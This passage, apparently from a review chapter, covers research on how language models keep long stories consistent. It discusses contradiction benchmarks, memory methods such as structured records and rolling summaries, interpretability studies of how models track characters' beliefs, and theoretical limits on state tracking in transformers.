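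Factual details and timelines produced the most errors. Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story, but their averages suggest a slightly earlier position. For six of the seven kinds of error they list, the original fact appears on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through, and the contradiction 34 to 49 per cent. If both passages fell at random, the averages would be 33 and 67 per cent, so the errors came earlier than chance would predict. Models may make more mistakes while they are still introducing people and places, or o4-mini may catch a larger share of the errors in the opening than in the rest of the story.

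The distance between the two passages varies with the kind of error. On average, contradictions about geography came 31 per cent of the story's length after the original fact, or about 2,800 words later in a 9,000-word story. Confusions of perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "she", came only 5 per cent of the length later and usually concerned the same scene. Avoiding contradictions about geography therefore requires memory of more distant text.

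The researchers also measured the entropy of two Qwen3 models' next-word probabilities. In passages with errors, entropy was 12 per cent higher than in the text as a whole for one model and 19 per cent higher for the other. The researchers propose using high entropy as a warning sign. This might work, but errors often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. It would be fairer to compare the errors with correct names, dates and numbers from the same stories.

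ConStory-Bench provides little evidence about whether models track what each character knows. In Wan and Chen's later experiments with the same categories, knowledge errors never exceeded 0.13 per 10,000 words. However, the definition of a knowledge error mainly covers knowledge that doesn't suit a character's education or era, such as a medieval peasant using modern terms. A checker using this definition could easily miss a scene in which Marta mentions a promise she never heard.

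### Interactive stories

In NCP-Bench, Ma and colleagues' test based on 100 films, a second model plays a character and tries to push the narrator into mistakes. If a guard has the only key, for instance, the player might steal it, break down the door or lie about already having it. The narrator has to respond without contradicting what the story has established.

Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the character and also checks every reply against a list of current facts. A reply fails if it contradicts a fact, breaks a plot rule (for example, that a betrayal must come after an alliance), or ignores what the player did. The first confirmed failure ends the story, so this scoring is much harsher than counting errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5.2, the best model, kept 42 per cent of stories intact for 20 turns. If the risk of failure was the same at every turn, about 96 per cent of its replies were error-free,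 since 0.958^20 ≈ 0.42.

Counting turns before a conflict also favours models that advance the plot slowly. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but covered only 10 per cent of the plot, while DeepSeek V3.2 lasted 16 turns and covered 15 per cent. Only 3.5 per cent of the 600 stories, told by six models, reached the 100-turn limit without a conflict.

Some failures are debatable. In one example, a character is on a bridge and later in a doorway, with no account of how he got there, but many readers would assume he walked. Still, human experts who reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o mini disputed only four. The choice of checker made a modest difference. Three checkers found contradictions of fact in 60, 64 and 67 per cent of that model's stories.

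Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a cooperative player. Contradictions of fact occurred in 56 per cent of stories, compared with 60 per cent with a hostile player, and the researchers conclude that hostile players are not the only reason the test is hard. But these percentages understate the effect of hostile players, because stories lasted 46 turns on average with a cooperative player and 22 with a hostile one. The hostile player more than doubled the rate of contradictions of fact, from about 1.2 to 2.7 per 100 turns.

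HiAgent, a memory system that summarises earlier parts of the interaction, cut the share of stories that broke plot rules from 26 to 4 per cent. The share with contradictions of fact barely changed, at 59 per cent, but because the stories lasted longer, the rate of these contradictions fell to about 2.0 per 100 turns. But HiAgent ignored the player's actions in 38 per cent of stories, up from 13 per cent, perhaps because its summaries lost the details of those actions.

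### Writing from an explicit state

In September 2026, Wan and Chen tested whether their structured record of characters, past events and unresolved obligations makes long stories more consistent. They compared it with a rolling summary, which a model rewrites after every chapter. In each comparison, the same model wrote both stories from the same outline. Neither method includes the text of earlier chapters in the prompt for a new one, but the model with the structured record can search and reread those chapters.

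When a judge read whole stories by an earlier version of the system, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The rate per word had halved, probably because the judge stopped listing every error. Wan and Chen therefore had it check roughly the last 10,000 words against the whole story and report only contradictions that surfaced in those words. They also counted every reported contradiction, even when several were of the same kind. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, with the rolling summary first and the structured record second.

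| Length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2, 6.4 | 6.7, 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9, 8.4 | 9.0, 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5, 8.9 | 9.1, 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8, 7.2 | 9.4, 7.2 |

In 100,000-word stories, the structured record reduced contradictions by 39 per cent for DeepSeek and 23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with a summary. It made no difference for Luna at 10,000 words, presumably because a summary can still hold most of what matters in a short story. The two methods cost about the same, roughly $1.30 to $1.40 for a 100,000-word story by DeepSeek.

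These rates are far higher than those in ConStory-Bench, but the judge and its instructions were different, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The judge also overcounted: it caught 119 of 120 planted contradictions under the right category, but typically listed each one under about four kinds of error, and it reported an error of the kind being tested in a quarter of the control passages that had none. This matters less for the comparison between methods, since the same judge scored both. When each kind of error was counted only once, the gap at 100,000 words was still clear for DeepSeek (7.2 against 4.9), but the gap for Luna (5.8 against 4.9) could be due to chance.

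The record accounts for only part of the benefit; models apparently also benefit from being able to check the original wording. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised contradictions from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words, and removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting chapters raised them to 9.8. With the rolling summary, the rate was 10.9.

One pair of stories shows how a summary can introduce errors. In the plot, a videotape affects only people born after 1990, so dates of birth matter. In the version with the rolling summary, Daniel's birthday is 14 March in an early chapter, but it later changes to 17 October in the summary and in a chapter near the end. In the version with the structured record, his year of birth stays the same throughout.

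The record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter. In a later chapter, Luna calls him Bishop Haldane and enters the new name in the record, and the name Armitage never appears again. Luna could have searched the opening chapter for the bishop's name, but it rarely searched at all. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new entry against the earlier chapters before adding it to the record, which their system doesn't yet do.

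## What happens inside the model

Wan and Chen's written record showed where Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane. When a model answers without such a record, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model tracked the story or used a shortcut. Better tests can help distinguish the two, and researchers can also change the information stored inside the model and check whether its answer changes.

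A transformer represents each token as a vector, and each of its layers adds to that vector in turn. Part of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens, through a process called attention. By the upper layers, the vector for "clock" in Marta's story may therefore include information about the letter hidden there and about Tomas, who hid it.

### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

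A probe tests whether information can be read from these vectors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on false-belief stories with two seven-billion-parameter models. Probes could read what the protagonist believed and, separately, what was true.

The two models therefore contained both pieces of information, but finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe is trained to find any pattern that predicts the right label, and many patterns in a vector may have no effect on the output. The early dispute about beakers and the probe for contradictions also showed that a probe can score well by detecting something simpler than the state.

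Activation patching tests for use. Researchers run a model on two texts, copy a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and let the model finish. They can also copy only part of the vector. If h_o comes from the original text and h_c from the other one, the new vector is

h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o,

where P picks out the directions that seem to hold the information and I − P keeps everything else. If the answer changes as predicted, the copied part influences it.

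In a study of objects in numbered boxes, Tang and colleagues found a clear case of a model storing information that it doesn't use. In an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes on CodeLlama-13B could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2", and did better at "2". But the model listed the jar again only when the researchers erased this information at "jar", not when they erased it at "2". The model evidently relied on a mark attached to the jar itself, rather than to the jar's being in Box 2, which explains why it often treated a removed object as gone from every box. The more accurate probe would have wrongly suggested that the model kept the boxes separate.

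The same study suggests that the model works out a box's contents only when asked about that box, rather than updating the whole state as it reads. At the last word before the answer, probes could tell with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether an object was in the box the question named (chance was about 50 per cent). Probes for where each object was, regardless of the question, stayed below 30 per cent (chance was about 12 per cent). The probes could detect only information in a simple, linear form, so the model could still keep a running record in some other form.

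### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models answer questions about what a character believes. Their dataset, CausalToM, consists of template stories in which two characters each do something to a different object. In one, set in a busy restaurant, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other does. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

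The researchers studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, which answered 88 to 97 per cent of such questions correctly. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had got right. On their account, the model answers the question about Carla's cup in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
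2. It copies the marks for the character and the container into the vector of the drink. The vector for "coffee" now records that it belongs with the second character and the second container.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, their marks reach the final token. Attention finds the drink with matching marks and brings back its position, "second drink".
4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word itself, and brings back "coffee".

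The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the later token holds a pointer, the earlier token holds a matching address, and next to the address is the payload that the model retrieves. The match works through the formula for attention. The weight that the final token gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

exp(q · k_s / √d),

where q comes from the final token's vector, k_s from the earlier token's, and d is the length of both. A pointer and its address produce a large q · k_s, so most of the weight goes to the right drink. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they can't predict what a later question will ask, so it helps to store information where attention can find it again.

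The best evidence comes from a second story with different drinks, in which Carla's cup comes first and the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's vector from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the vector contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. This makes sense if the vector holds "first drink" at those layers.

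Other swaps tested the earlier steps. The paper plots their success rates by layer, and the ranges below are where the predicted change appeared most clearly:

| Vectors replaced in Llama 3 70B | Layers | Effect on the answer "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| The characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | Becomes "beer" |
| Both drinks, taken from the same story with its two sentences reversed | 33–38 | Becomes "beer" |
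| The final token | 34–52 | Becomes "beer" |
| The final token | After 56 | Becomes "tea" |

In the second row, each drink's vector replaces one for the same word, so only the information about order differs. The answer still changes, which is hard to explain if the model simply links "Carla" with "coffee".

### When one character sees another

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. The model creates a marker for the relation between the two characters, keeps one copy at the sentence about who can see whom, and passes another to the tokens that follow. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and can use it to answer questions about Bob.

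To test this, the researchers took vectors from a story in which the character can see the other's action and copied them into one in which the character can't. They then checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the vectors for the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those for the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both together did, as one would expect if the two copies have to match. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves Carla's position in the order of characters, but describe this as speculation.

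The CausalToM stories are much simpler than fiction. They state who can see whom, and the prompt spells out that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing. In Marta's story, by contrast, the reader has to infer from her trip to the ferry that she missed the move. The CausalToM characters also either know what a container holds or have no belief about it, so nobody has a false belief. The researchers found similar lookbacks in Llama 3 70B on BigToM, which includes false beliefs, but they call that evidence preliminary. None of the models they tried consistently handled the version with visibility when the stories had three characters, three objects and three states. Because the researchers studied only questions that the models got right, the results don't explain the errors.

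Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts in which a belief conflicts with the facts, such as one where Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. In three families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found a part of the vectors that controlled which colour the model named. A part identified from questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well on questions about reality, so it stored a colour without marking whether it was believed or real. Yet in one of the models, a probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. As with the jar, the probe detected information that didn't control the answer at that point.

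The choice between belief and reality depended on another part, at the end of the question. When the researchers copied this part from a text about a different object in a third colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time, and the third colour never appeared. When they removed the part for beliefs from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on what Anna thinks fell from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. If stories work the same way, a model could store both locations of Marta's letter correctly and still answer from the wrong point of view.

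### Components that respond to stories

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked for parts of a model that are more active when a text is more story-like. They rated texts from 1 to 5 on how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid the world is, then averaged the ratings to get each text's "narrativity". They searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for attention heads, neurons and features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's vectors using a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time.

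In Llama, 1,211 features passed this threshold, about 0.1 per cent of the total. Switching them off made text harder for the model to predict, and the effect was greater the more story-like the text was (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random features). It also changed what the model wrote, lowering its scores on story and explanation prompts combined by 1.5 points for characters, 1.2 for events and 1.0 for world. With the character-related features off, a request for a story about repairing a bicycle produced advice on how to repair one. Neurons had smaller effects, and attention heads had little effect.

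The researchers also tested the models on XStoryCloze, a version of the Story Cloze Test in several languages. Switching off the story-related features lowered accuracy on the English stories by 9.1 points for Gemma and 6.4 for Llama, compared with switching off random features. Gemma also lost 5 to 8 points in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, while Llama's changes in those languages could be due to chance. On CosmosQA, which asks about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts, Gemma lost 2.8 points and Llama lost 1.6. There was no comparable loss on science questions.

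These features clearly influence storytelling, but the study is weak evidence about whether the model tracks narrative state. A story can have vivid characters and clear events and still contradict itself, for example by changing the colour of its hero's eyes. A classifier can also do well on the Story Cloze Test by using the style of the endings, so the lower scores may partly reflect a weaker preference for endings that sound right. Some of the features most strongly linked to narrativity have automatically generated descriptions such as "punctuation and sentence endings". The feature groups were also hard to separate, since switching off the character features lowered event scores more than switching off the event features did.

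### Longer lists and whole books

Marking characters as first and second may not work for the cast of a novel. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie". With 20 such facts, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour after patching, and the other answers it influenced were spread over neighbouring facts.

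The models made up for this with two other methods, finding "Ann" through the word bound to it, "pie", or through a direct pointer to "Ann" itself. An account combining all three methods had 95 per cent agreement with the models' next-word probabilities, and it held when unrelated text separated the facts. Lookups can therefore work over longer inputs, but the facts in these lists never change.

None of the studies cited here shows such a mechanism in book-length text. The CausalToM stories are a few sentences long, and the texts that Liu and colleagues used to find their components have a median length of 104 words. Patching a novel would also be difficult, because it requires a second version that differs in one known respect and is otherwise parallel. It is still unknown whether a model uses the same kind of lookup to find Marta's letter 200 pages after Tomas hid it.

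### Writing the state down

A model can also track a story by writing out the story's state before it answers. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* compares several ways of doing this on its generated stories, each with 20 actions and four characters. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B to write different kinds of notes, then tested them on 252 questions about new stories, repeating the experiment three times.

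In a short example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, and Julia moves it to a leather pouch. One copy of the model repeats each sentence and then writes the current state, including Nicholas's belief that the harmonica is still in the bag. Another repeats each sentence and notes only what has just happened and who is present. A third quotes only the sentences that matter to the question.

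| Notes before the answer | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, with the full relevant state | 852 | 86.6% |
| Key sentences only | 38 | 69.4% |
| Every sentence, with the local change | 648 | 43.8% |

About three quarters of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would score roughly 46 per cent. The narrating model therefore did no better than chance, despite writing hundreds of tokens. It wrote that Julia was alone when she moved the harmonica, but left working out what Nicholas would believe until the end. The notes with key sentences were very short but included a running answer, such as "answer now: canvas bag". Accuracy apparently improved because the model carried the state forward, not because it wrote more. When the model wrote the state less often, accuracy fell until it was no better than without notes.

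A related experiment with equations shows that such a model uses what it writes. The researchers replaced the current equation in the model's notes with one from another problem. A model trained to write the equation after every step tended to ignore its earlier work and solve the new equation. This is much like patching, except that the swapped information is in the text. Relying on written states is also a weakness, because a mistake in one carries over to later steps, as the bishop's wrong name did.

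To track state in one pass, a model must combine all the relevant events when the question arrives. If it writes the state down as it goes, it can update it one event at a time. The experiment doesn't show that stronger models need to write it down, since the model tested was small and its training examples showed which beliefs mattered to each question. But the result may help explain why more reasoning barely improved GPT-5's predictions of what a character would do next, since extra reasoning about the plot won't necessarily include a record of who knows what.

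### Limits on tracking in one pass

There is also a theoretical reason why writing can help. Suppose someone hides a different object under each of five cups and keeps swapping the cups. The arrangement after each swap depends on the one before:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t),

where s_t is the arrangement after swap t and x_t is the swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why this is difficult for a transformer. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so each update that needs the previous result has to happen in a higher layer, and eventually there are no layers left. A model can combine some kinds of update into a single step, so it doesn't always need another layer for every event.

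A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot handle an unlimited number of updates in the hardest cases, which include this shell game. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that this result depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which says roughly that some problems need circuits whose depth grows with the length of the input, even if only slowly. A model can avoid the limit by writing out each state, because the written state becomes new input and starts again at the bottom layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites proofs that transformers can solve these problems if the number of written steps is proportional to the length of the input.

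Most facts in a story are easier to track than the cups. Once Tomas puts the letter behind the clock, its earlier places no longer affect where it is, so a model only has to find the last move. Gossip is closer to the hard cases, because whether a secret has reached Marta may depend on a long chain of people, each of whom had to hear it before passing it on. But the theory concerns inputs of unlimited length, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cautions that it doesn't establish why models make errors on finite ones. The theory is especially unlikely to explain mistakes about two-sentence stories, such as the one in which Mary buys mouldy crisps.
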